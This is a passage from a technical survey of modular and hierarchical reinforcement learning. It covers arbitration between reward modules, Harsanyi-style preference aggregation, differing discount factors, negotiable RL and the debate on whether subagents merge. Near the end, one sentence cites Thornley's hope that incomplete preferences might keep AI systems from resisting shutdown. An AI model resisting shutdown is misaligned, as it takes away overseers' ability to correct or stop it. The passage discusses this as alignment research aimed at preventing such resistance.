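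The second step shows that rankings alone produce a dictator. Suppose FindFood ranks north first, then east, then south, while AvoidWolf ranks east first, then south, then north. Both rank east above south, so the arbitrator must too. If it ranks north below east, AvoidWolf has overridden FindFood on north versus east. If it ranks north level with east or higher, north is also above south, so FindFood has overridden AvoidWolf on north versus south. Either way, one module has overridden the other on some pair, and by independence it will do so whenever the two disagree about that pair in the same way.

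This advantage then extends to other pairs of moves. Suppose the arbitrator always ranks east above north when AvoidWolf does. Now suppose AvoidWolf ranks east first, north second and west third, while FindFood ranks north first. The arbitrator puts east above north because AvoidWolf does, and north above west because both modules do. It must therefore put east above west, even if FindFood ranks west above east. Repeating the argument with other moves shows that the arbitrator follows AvoidWolf's ranking on every pair. With more than two modules, a similar argument applies to groups of modules, and it shrinks the group whose shared ranking the arbitrator follows until only one module is left.

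With only two actions, no third action connects one pair with another, and a rule like "go north unless every module ranks south above north" meets all the conditions.

The proof also assumes that the arbitrator's choices follow one consistent ranking. Its conclusion does not apply to majority voting, which violates this assumption. With three modules, one majority can prefer north to east, another east to south, and a third south to north. The system then has no dictator, but its behaviour is not coherent.

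Adding Q-values meets every condition except scale invariance. Other designs give up something else, or give up scale invariance on purpose.

### W-learning

In Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, modules compete for control of a robot according to how much each would lose if another module's action were carried out. Each module i suggests its own best action aᵢ, together with a number W for the current state. The robot carries out the suggestion with the highest W. Every module that didn't win then updates its W:

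Wᵢ ← (1 − α)Wᵢ + α[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′))]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update. The expression in square brackets is the return the module predicted for its own suggestion minus the return it now expects after the winner's action. Over time, W approaches the module's average loss from not being in control. The winner's W stays fixed. If it were updated, it would fall towards zero, another module would take over, and control would switch back and forth forever.

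In the rabbit's original table of four moves, FindFood suggests north and AvoidWolf suggests south. FindFood would lose 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if the rabbit went south, and AvoidWolf would lose 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 if it went north, so AvoidWolf wins. With two modules whose W-values start at zero, this method always selects the suggestion with the higher summed Q-value, which here is south, with 0.7 against 0.2 for north. The rabbit can't choose the compromise, east, because neither module suggests it.

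Competition can still produce useful behaviour that neither module has a reward for. Humphrys describes a robot with a Food module and a Hide module. Hide always suggests going to the nest, with a W of 9. Food suggests going to the food, with a W of 10 when the robot is carrying none and 5 when it is carrying some. The robot therefore fetches food and takes it to the nest. "Bring food home" sums up this behaviour well, though Food's reward concerns only food and Hide's reward concerns only hiding.

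However, the modules' rewards don't always determine which module wins. Humphrys sketches a proof that the competition for each state eventually settles on one winner, since each change of winner requires a larger loss than the last and there are finitely many losses. But more than one winner may be possible. In one example, module 1 loses 3 if module 2 is in control, module 2 loses 9 if module 3 is in control, and no other combination causes any loss. If module 2 is in control first, module 1's W rises to 3 and module 1 takes over permanently. If module 3 is in control first, module 2's W rises to 9 and module 2 takes over permanently, because module 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it. Two robots with identical modules and rewards could therefore behave differently because different modules happened to be in control early in training.

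W-learning is intentionally not scale-invariant. Humphrys argued that a predator-avoiding module with a penalty of 10 for seeing a predator should win more often than one with a penalty of 0.1, and that making the two equal would remove a useful way to express priorities. To find good priorities, Humphrys searched over whole collections of reward functions with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate solutions. The algorithm kept the collections whose robots did best on a separate fitness test, so that test ultimately determined how food was weighed against safety.

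### Giving every module an equal say

Sometimes the designer has no sensible way to set an exchange rate between modules' rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers agents whose modules represent moral theories. One module's reward might measure total well-being and another's might count broken rules, with no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend only on its *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it, and not on the size of its rewards.

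In their first method, *Nash voting*, each module has the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and the system scales the votes by credence. The modules learn to spend their budgets in whatever way best serves their own rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without a formal proof, that this preserves independence but gives up unanimity. Nash voting can also ignore an increase in what is at stake for one module, since a module has no reason to save its budget when little is at stake, and it can rule out compromise actions that are no module's favourite. Training was often unstable. (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, also let self-interested modules trade for control, but design the rules of trade so that the equilibrium matches the optimum for an overall objective.)

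Their second method, *variance voting*, divides each module's Q-values by a measure of how much those values typically vary between actions, then adds the results. For the rabbit's table alone, with equal credences, the totals are about 2.2 for east, 1.6 for south, 0.8 for north and 0.1 for west. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten multiplies both its Q-values and their spread by ten, so the totals don't change.

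Variance voting does not satisfy independence. Suppose the rabbit gains a fifth move, jumping onto the wolf, to which FindFood assigns 0.3 and AvoidWolf assigns −10. The rabbit never makes this move, but adding it greatly increases the spread of AvoidWolf's values, so the differences between AvoidWolf's values for the other four moves count for much less. North now totals about 2.2 and east about 1.6, so the rabbit goes north, towards the danger.

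Because Ecoffet and Lehman's modules learn by a form of Sarsa, the earlier result about sums applies. If the spreads are constant, the system acts like a single learner whose reward is a weighted sum of the module rewards, with each weight equal to the module's credence divided by its spread. The system has a coherent goal, but the weights partly reflect the environment it trained in. An agent with the same modules and credences could trade food for safety at a different rate if it trained where different actions were available.

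### An arbitrator with a reward of its own

At each step, Simpkins and Isbell's arbitrator, *Arbi-Q*, chooses a module and the agent carries out that module's preferred action, so the arbitrator never compares the modules' values. It uses Sarsa to learn which module to choose, with its own reward for meals and safety. All the modules learn from the action as well.

Simpkins and Isbell describe this design as giving up non-dictatorship, since the arbitrator is a special module that always gets its way. They follow Bhat and colleagues, who proposed a "benevolent dictator" but didn't specify how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell also say that the other conditions will still hold by Arrow's theorem, but the theorem shows only that an arbitrator must give up at least one condition, not that giving up one guarantees the rest. Scale invariance does hold, because rescaling a module's rewards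 leaves its preferred action unchanged.

To test this, they compared Arbi-Q with adding Q-values in the rabbit's world, first with the usual rewards and then with AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by ten. The rate of random exploration fell steadily from 0.4. They paused learning a hundred times during each run to measure the current policy's average score per step over 1,000 episodes. The learning curves show that the two methods reached similar scores with the usual rewards. With the larger AvoidWolf rewards, the additive system settled at a clearly lower score, while Arbi-Q's score didn't fall. Arbi-Q also learned equally well when its modules used Q-learning, because errors in the modules' values affect it only if they change a preferred action.

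The score in these tests was the arbitrator's reward, so Arbi-Q trained on the quantity that the experiment measured, while the additive system trained on the sum of the module rewards. Under the usual rewards, these two goals agree, which helps to explain why both methods did well. After the tenfold change they no longer agree, so the additive system's lower score doesn't show that it had become incoherent or was bad at maximising its own sum.

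In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) retested Arbi-Q in a similar rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. They confirmed that it was robust to reward scales but found that it learned slowly and settled on inferior policies. They explain that the predator in their rabbit world is almost always close behind, so the agent ignores a nearby threat when the arbitrator chooses the food module, but doesn't collect food if the arbitrator always chooses the predator module. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge the same limitation, that the best action may be one that no module prefers.

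Gupta and colleagues' system, *GRACIAS*, has an arbitrator that gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state and learns these weights from an overall reward. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values, which makes compromises possible again. GRACIAS worked well even when the modules' scales were badly mismatched, and it reached about the same final performance as a single network trained on the whole task, usually after less training. The additive system used for comparison had Q-learning modules, so errors from summing their values, and not just the mismatched scales, may have contributed to its poor results.

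For the rabbit's original table, the different arbitrators give these moves:

| Arbitrator | Main condition given up | Original rewards | FindFood × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Q-values | Scale invariance | East | North |
| W-learning | Scale invariance | South | North |
| Variance voting | Independence | East | East |
| Arbi-Q | Non-dictatorship | North or south, depending on its reward | No change |
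| GRACIAS | Non-dictatorship | North, east or south, depending on its reward | No change |

In the last two designs, the system-level goal comes from the arbitrator's reward. Making FindFood's rewards ten times as large doesn't change what the rabbit does once it has learned, but doubling the arbitrator's reward for a meal could make the rabbit take more risks for food. The module rewards still affect how well the system can pursue its goal. If someone reversed AvoidWolf's reward so that it sought out the wolf, Arbi-Q would learn not to choose that module when the wolf was near, but the rabbit would have no good way to escape.

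This solution requires the designer to write an overall reward, which is often what people hoped to avoid by using modules. Humphrys considered an earlier system in which a robot learned which module to obey, and objected that someone would have to design a global reward for it. Rewarding the completed task is easy, but deciding what to reward along the way can be hard. Simpkins and Isbell consider writing this reward a small burden and suggest thinking of it as the score in a video game. Writing such a reward is easy for a rabbit with two needs, but they agree that the techniques for doing so need more work.

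### How conflict can help learning

Conflict between modules isn't always a defect. In Dulberg and colleagues' experiments on balancing bodily needs, the agent has four internal variables, comparable to water or sugar levels. Each starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5, and falls by 0.004 per step. The agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner, and moving to a location raises each variable by the amount of the matching resource there. The agent observes its own levels and the resources in the three-by-three area around it, and it learns over a single run of 30,000 steps.

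Dulberg and colleagues gave the single network and the four-module agent about 1.09 million trainable parameters each. Every module received the full input, so any advantage the modular agent had didn't come from simpler inputs. The modular agent chose the action with the highest sum of Q-values across its modules.

The single network needed a carefully chosen period of random exploration at the start. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, even when its exploration dropped to the minimum of 1% after a single step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's influence on the agent's behavior provides exploration for the others. When the water module's values bring the agent to water, the sugar module learns about a part of the grid where its own values would not have led the agent.

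In a second test, they held one variable at 20 from the midpoint of each run. Over 50 runs of each agent, the single network became noticeably worse at controlling the other three variables and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

The second result is less clear evidence for modularity than it seems, because the two agents had different goals. If dᵢ is a variable's distance from its set point, each module's reward is the reduction in dᵢ², so the module rewards add up to the reduction in

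d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²

The single network's reward is instead the reduction in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

which gives much more weight to the largest deviation. Fixing a variable at 20 makes its distance 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. Suppose that one other variable then improves from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1 while the remaining two are at their set points. The module for that variable receives 4 − 1 = 3. The single network would also have received 3 if the fourth variable had been at its set point, but it now receives only about 0.03. Its reward for looking after the other variables has almost disappeared, and a modular agent's rewards can't be affected in this way. A single network trained on the sum of squares might have coped much better, but Dulberg and colleagues didn't test one.

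The set-up also favoured adding Q-values. All the variables had the same set point, starting level and reward formula, so their reward scales matched. The discount factor was 0.5, the best value for the single network, and a low discount factor also makes Q-learning modules less likely to get stuck between goals. The needs could also be satisfied. Once a variable reaches its set point, its module has little to gain, and the other modules have more influence over the agent's movements. FindFood's need is never satisfied, because another meal is always worth 1.

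A follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), also credits the modular design with better adaptation, and suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". As a next step, Dulberg and colleagues had proposed replacing the simple sum in their simulated agents with another reinforcement learner. This learner, which would require its own reward, would adjust the weight of each need as circumstances change.

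## Can separate preferences be merged into one consistent preference?

It is very hard to give a system consistent preferences that respect those of its parts without adding the parts' preferences together in some way. The economist John Harsanyi reached this conclusion in 1955 while studying how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to artificial agents and shows that problems arise when the parts have different discount factors.

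### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, such as a 70% chance of one meal and a 50% chance of two. It assumes that every part, and also the whole, obeys the axioms of expected utility:

- *Ordering*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
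- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

An agent that obeys these axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

One more condition connects the parts to the whole. Under *Pareto indifference*, if every part is indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole. It follows that the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus a constant:

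V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The weights are the same in every situation and for every plan.

To see why, describe each gamble by the list of average utilities it gives the parts. Two gambles with the same list leave every part indifferent, so they must have the same utility for the whole. The whole's utility therefore depends only on the list. A coin toss between two gambles has a list halfway between theirs, and its utility for the whole must also be halfway between theirs. The same is true of any other mixture, and the only functions that behave this way are weighted sums plus a constant. (Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors have proved the theorem in several ways.)

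Pareto indifference rules out some coherent system-level goals. Suppose two modules each keep one bodily variable near its set point, and each has utility −d², where d is the variable's distance from that point. In gamble A, a coin toss decides whether both variables are at their set points or both are 2 away. In gamble B, the toss decides which variable is 2 away while the other is at its set point. Each module averages −2 in both gambles, so a whole that satisfies Pareto indifference must be indifferent between them. But suppose the whole's utility is −√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴), the formula behind the single network's reward in Dulberg and colleagues' experiments. This averages about −2.8 for A and −4 for B, so the whole prefers A. Its goal is coherent, but it does not merge the modules' preferences in Harsanyi's sense, because it depends on whether the two deviations happen together.

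If the parts are people, A is the more equal gamble because both people do well or both do badly. Many critics have objected that the theorem rules out caring about this kind of equality, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists several contributions to that debate.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. They can be zero or even negative. Pitis accepts this on purpose, so that if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the group can prefer the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. A stronger condition, under which the whole must prefer whatever some parts prefer and no part opposes, makes all the weights positive. Their sizes still have to come from somewhere else and, as with the rabbit's rewards, mean nothing apart from the scales of the utilities they multiply. (The theorem is compatible with Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of parts and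 doesn't say how the weights should respond if those parts change.)

### Parts that discount the future differently

An agent that acts over time also has to follow through on its plans. Pitis therefore adds *dynamic consistency*, which means the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match its preferences when tomorrow comes.

In Pitis's example, an agent can either work or play each day. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for a day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent evaluates each plan under both objectives and adds the results:

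| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

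This happens because the agent evaluates playing tomorrow differently once tomorrow arrives. Playing today instead of starting work gains 0.5 and loses 3.00 − 2.70 = 0.30, so it is worthwhile. From today's point of view, playing tomorrow as well would gain only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so it isn't worthwhile. But when tomorrow comes, the gain and loss are again 0.5 and 0.30, so playing is worthwhile after all.

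If offered a binding plan on the first day, this agent would choose to work on every day except the first. But anyone who watched it act without one would conclude that play was its only goal. No single ranking of the four plans explains both choices.

Choosing different weights doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose the whole's value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Part 1 discounts its value for the rest of the plan by γ₁, and part 2 discounts its own by γ₂. Dynamic consistency requires the whole to discount the combined value by a single factor γ. Leaving out constants, this gives

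w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ = γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the parts' values for the rest of the plan. If the available plans are varied enough for V₁ and V₂ to change separately, the equation can hold for all of them only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. Unless one of the weights is zero, all three discount factors must be equal. The need for a shared discount factor is therefore not peculiar to Sarsa modules.

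The proof assumes that the same weights apply at every step, whatever happened before. Pitis drops this assumption and multiplies each part's weight by that part's discount factor after every step. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play now adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and loses 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. The agent calculated the same figures the day before, so it goes to work as planned.

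The agent can do this by remembering one extra number per objective instead of its whole history. Adding these numbers to the state makes the combined reward Markovian again. The repaired agent has a coherent system-level goal, but no reward that depends only on the original state and action can express it, even though each separate reward depends only on those.

The repair is awkward because the first day's preferences govern every later day. Play loses 44% of its weight relative to work each day, so after ten days its relative weight is below 0.3%. Pitis compares this to a generation that must carry out its ancestors' wishes, and proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the weights move part of the way back to the current preferences at each step. In one test, the agent's preferences gradually shifted towards playing every tenth day. With a historical discount factor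 of 0.9, the best course was to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this was worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. An agent that completely ignored its earlier preferences scored 2.635.

A designer could also give all the objectives the same discount factor. That makes an ordinary merger possible, but it changes at least one of the preferences before merging them.

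### Parts with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives what replaces the fixed weights when people's probabilities differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develop the result. These papers are about people who share a machine, but the mathematics applies equally to modules with different models of the world.

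In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. For each, a whole cake has a utility of 30, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are reversed. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

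No robot with fixed weights can offer Alice and Bob this. The colour doesn't affect the utilities, so it doesn't affect their weighted sum. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot gives Bob the whole cake when r is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake when r is above 2/3, and cuts it in half when r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there is a tie, which the robot could break by colour, but Critch and Russell show that one of them would still expect at most 20.

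The weights therefore have to change with what the robot observes. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, each calculated using that person's own beliefs. Each person's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the robot's observations so far. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If both people have the same beliefs, their weights always change by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct.

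The weights can shift drastically. After three independent observations that Alice thought nine times as likely as Bob did, her weight is 729 times his. A module with a poor model of the world could lose almost all its influence this way, even if it had a lot at stake.

The robot's behaviour is still coherent. It acts like a single agent that doesn't know whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. The starting weights are its initial probabilities for these two possibilities, and it updates them by the ordinary rules of probability. But someone who had only seen it divide red cakes might think it served Alice alone, and would have to show it a green one to discover its actual goal.

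This may not be a good way to merge preferences. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. Both people expect to gain from the bet only because they disagree about the colour. Pitis points out that such a bargain is bad for the group if the agent has better information than the people it serves, and suggests trying to unify their probabilities first. The designer of a modular system may be able to do this by giving every module the same model of the world.

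### When does every part gain by joining?

Pareto optimality rules out waste, but it doesn't guarantee that each part is better off in the group than alone. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) investigates when every part gains. It represents each part as a probability distribution over outcomes and interprets a high probability as a preference, so a part that favours food gives high probability to outcomes with food. This suits language models, which choose each piece of text from a probability distribution.

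There are two standard ways to pool such distributions. The *linear pool* takes their weighted average:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

This is equivalent to choosing one part at random, with the weights as probabilities, and letting it decide. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities instead, with the weights as exponents, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

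In a logarithmic pool, any one part can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a probability near zero, which makes the product small. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires, with log Pᵢ as the utility of part i.

Lee and colleagues also use log Pᵢ to measure a part's welfare. A part gains if its average log Pᵢ is higher when the pool chooses the outcome than when the part chooses alone.

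If there are only two outcomes, two parts with different distributions can't both gain. Suppose one part gives outcome A a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives A a probability of about 0.79. Both parts favour A, so the first gains because A becomes more likely than in its own distribution, and the second loses because A becomes less likely. If the parts favour different outcomes, both lose, because the pool lies between their distributions and makes each part's favourite less likely.

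The linear pool doesn't work with any number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues show that a part's gain equals

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and KL measures how far the pool differs from the part and is never negative. So a part can gain only if the pool is less uncertain than the part is. But an average of distributions is always at least as uncertain as the distributions are on average, so it can't be less uncertain than every one of them.

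With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can sometimes benefit every part. The following example uses Lee and colleagues' construction with equal weights and invented outcomes:

| Outcome | Part 1 | Part 2 | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Eat | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Hide | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

Both parts strongly favour resting, and each has a second choice that the other part almost rules out. Pooling their preferences nearly eliminates both second choices and makes resting more likely. Each part's welfare rises from about −0.33 to −0.20.

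Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of parts, no choice of weights allows every part to gain. They also show that a part made up of smaller parts can gain by joining a group while one of those smaller parts loses.

These results depend heavily on treating log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that training a language model maximises the log-probability of its training text. But this trains the model to predict the text, and predicting an outcome is different from preferring it. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 90% probability may still hope for sunshine.

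Even if one accepts the measure, calling the improvement in the table a benefit of cooperation is odd. If part 1 acted alone and always rested, its welfare would be about −0.11, which is higher than its welfare under the pool. The pool helps only by making the option both parts favour more likely to be chosen, and each part could have done that alone.

One of Lee and colleagues' own theorems shows how much depends on the assumption. It lets each part have a welfare function that is separate from its probabilities. Suppose there are two parts and two outcomes. Each part gives a probability of 0.9 to a different outcome but cares only about the one it thinks unlikely. An equally weighted pool gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so each part's chance of getting what it cares about rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Both parts therefore gain, even with only two outcomes, and the linear pool does just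 as well here. Separately rewarded modules are closer to this case, because their rewards provide a measure of welfare that doesn't have to match their probabilities.

A successful decomposition is also not evidence that a system really consists of those parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different parts. They acknowledge that the parts in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

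### Will parts merge of their own accord?

In all these cases, someone outside the system decides to merge the preferences. Parts that begin with separate preferences might also have a reason to merge them without being told to. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both for and against this idea.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, considers an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent (an indifferent agent would be willing to swap either way). No utility function describes these preferences, but nobody can exploit the agent, because it never pays for a series of trades that leads back to the option it started with.

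Such an agent behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member likes pepperoni and another likes mushrooms, the committee swaps one pizza for another only if neither objects. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Similarly, the traders in a financial market may each maximise a utility function, but the trades the market accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on past trades. In this view, a system can remain a collection of parts indefinitely without wasting anything.

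Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reject this conclusion. They argue that the members can do better by making a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both give up their vetoes, their committee can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

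The contract has to be fair to both. Suppose that over many evenings, with one offer each evening, John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy 10 times and anchovy for pepperoni 20 times. If both gave up their vetoes completely, John would gain 30 in total and David would gain nothing. So John gives up his veto for certain, and a single coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 10 evenings change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is that they have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings, and each of them gains 10.

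Without David's veto, the committee ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which is also the order of their summed utilities (8, 5, 4, 3 and 0). With his veto, the committee still won't swap between anchovy and pepperoni, but it ranks both above mushroom and below sausage, so one utility function can describe it by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same value.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this example. If a committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, some contract makes the members better off on average. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already describes the committee's choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, and that parts with utility functions have an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. The argument doesn't determine which utility function the combined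 system would maximise, because that depends on how the parts bargain.

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliot Thornley objected that the committee loses out because its veto rule is short-sighted, not because its preferences are incomplete. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The committee refuses the first swap and keeps the mushroom pizza. Thornley's alternative, the *Caprice Rule*, prohibits any sequence of swaps if another available sequence ends with something at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. This rules out keeping the mushroom pizza, because pepperoni is available and both utility functions rank it higher. The agent avoids the loss and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so it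 would gain nothing from a contract.

Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which swaps will be available later. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble and apply the same rule to gambles. Another participant argued that if there is only a 50% chance that pepperoni will be available after the swap to anchovy, keeping the mushroom pizza is a mistake, because accepting the anchovy leads either to something better or to something the agent can't compare with mushroom. Thornley disagreed, because an agent that always preferred such gambles would have circular preferences.

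Complete and incomplete preferences can also lead to different behaviour. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, it should pay a small amount to get a slightly improved version of B instead of A. If its preferences are incomplete, it may refuse to pay for either version of B. The pizza committee, for example, won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, even though both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

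Several other objections are about whether the parts can make the contract at all. Arranging it may use more resources than it gains. One participant in the discussion cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private can't always complete a worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. (This is less of a problem for modules if the designer can read their values directly.) Another pointed out that the contract works only if both kinds of swap are possible. If one step leads to something irreversible, such as a death, the swap meant to compensate the losing side may never happen. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that John and David might not agree on a contract if they expect different offers, although their differing expectations would also let them bet, as Alice and Bob did.

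A group can have a consistent merged preference that leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends Harsanyi's theorem to preferences that are incomplete or violate continuity. With a finite number of parts and suitable Pareto conditions, the whole's preference is still a sum of the parts' preferences, but the things being added are no longer ordinary numbers, and some totals may not be comparable.

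For modules like FindFood and AvoidWolf, the biggest gap in the argument is that they can't negotiate, because each one only estimates its own returns. Wentworth and Lorell recognise a related problem with their example, in which John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process might complete the preferences in advance. Thornley replied that this would be a result about what an outside optimiser does to a system, and that a designer might want incomplete preferences. Thornley hopes, for instance, that they could help keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. If an outside optimiser does complete the preferences, its standard for judging the system determines the relative weights of the modules' rewards, just as the arbitrator's reward did for the rabbit.

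## What does a hierarchy pursue when each level is rewarded for its own subtask?

In a hierarchy, only one lower-level module controls the agent at a time, so the designer doesn't need to merge the modules' preferences or weigh their rewards against each other. But the module in control acts on its own reward until its subtask ends, and doing well on the subtask can harm the overall task.

### Who receives which reward

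Three designs from the 1990s treat the lower level's reward differently, and later work has drawn on all of them.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, developed the theory of options, the sub-policies with rules for where they may start and when they end. In the simplest version, the designer writes the options, so the lower level has no reward at all. Only the upper level learns. When an option ends after k steps, the upper level moves its estimate for that option towards

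r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)

where r is the discounted total of the task's rewards while the option was running, s′ is the state in which it ended, and the maximum runs over the options o′ available there. This is Q-learning with options in place of actions. A decision problem whose actions can take different lengths of time is called a *semi-Markov decision process*.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999), the lower levels also learn. The designer defines each subtask by listing the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, the states in which it ends, and a pseudo-reward for each of those end states. The subtask's module learns to maximise the task's ordinary rewards until the subtask ends, plus the pseudo-reward for the state where it ends, without counting any later rewards.

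Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked places and take them to another. Each action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. The top-level task, Root, calls a subtask named Get and then one named Put, and both of these call Navigate to drive to a marked place. Suppose the passenger is one move to the north, and the destination is seven moves from there. The values at the different levels are −1 for moving north, 0 for the rest of Navigate, −1 for the rest of Get (picking up the passenger) and 12 for the rest of Root (seven moves, putting the passenger down and the reward of 20). The total is

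−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

which is the correct value of the whole trip.

When modules share control, each module's Q-value covers the whole future but counts only that module's reward. In MAXQ, each value covers a different stretch of time, and the values add up correctly because each is based on what the lower levels will actually do. Dietterich leaves pseudo-rewards out of this sum and uses them only to train the subtasks. The upper level can therefore still estimate the true value of calling a subtask, even if the subtask's module has learned something unhelpful.

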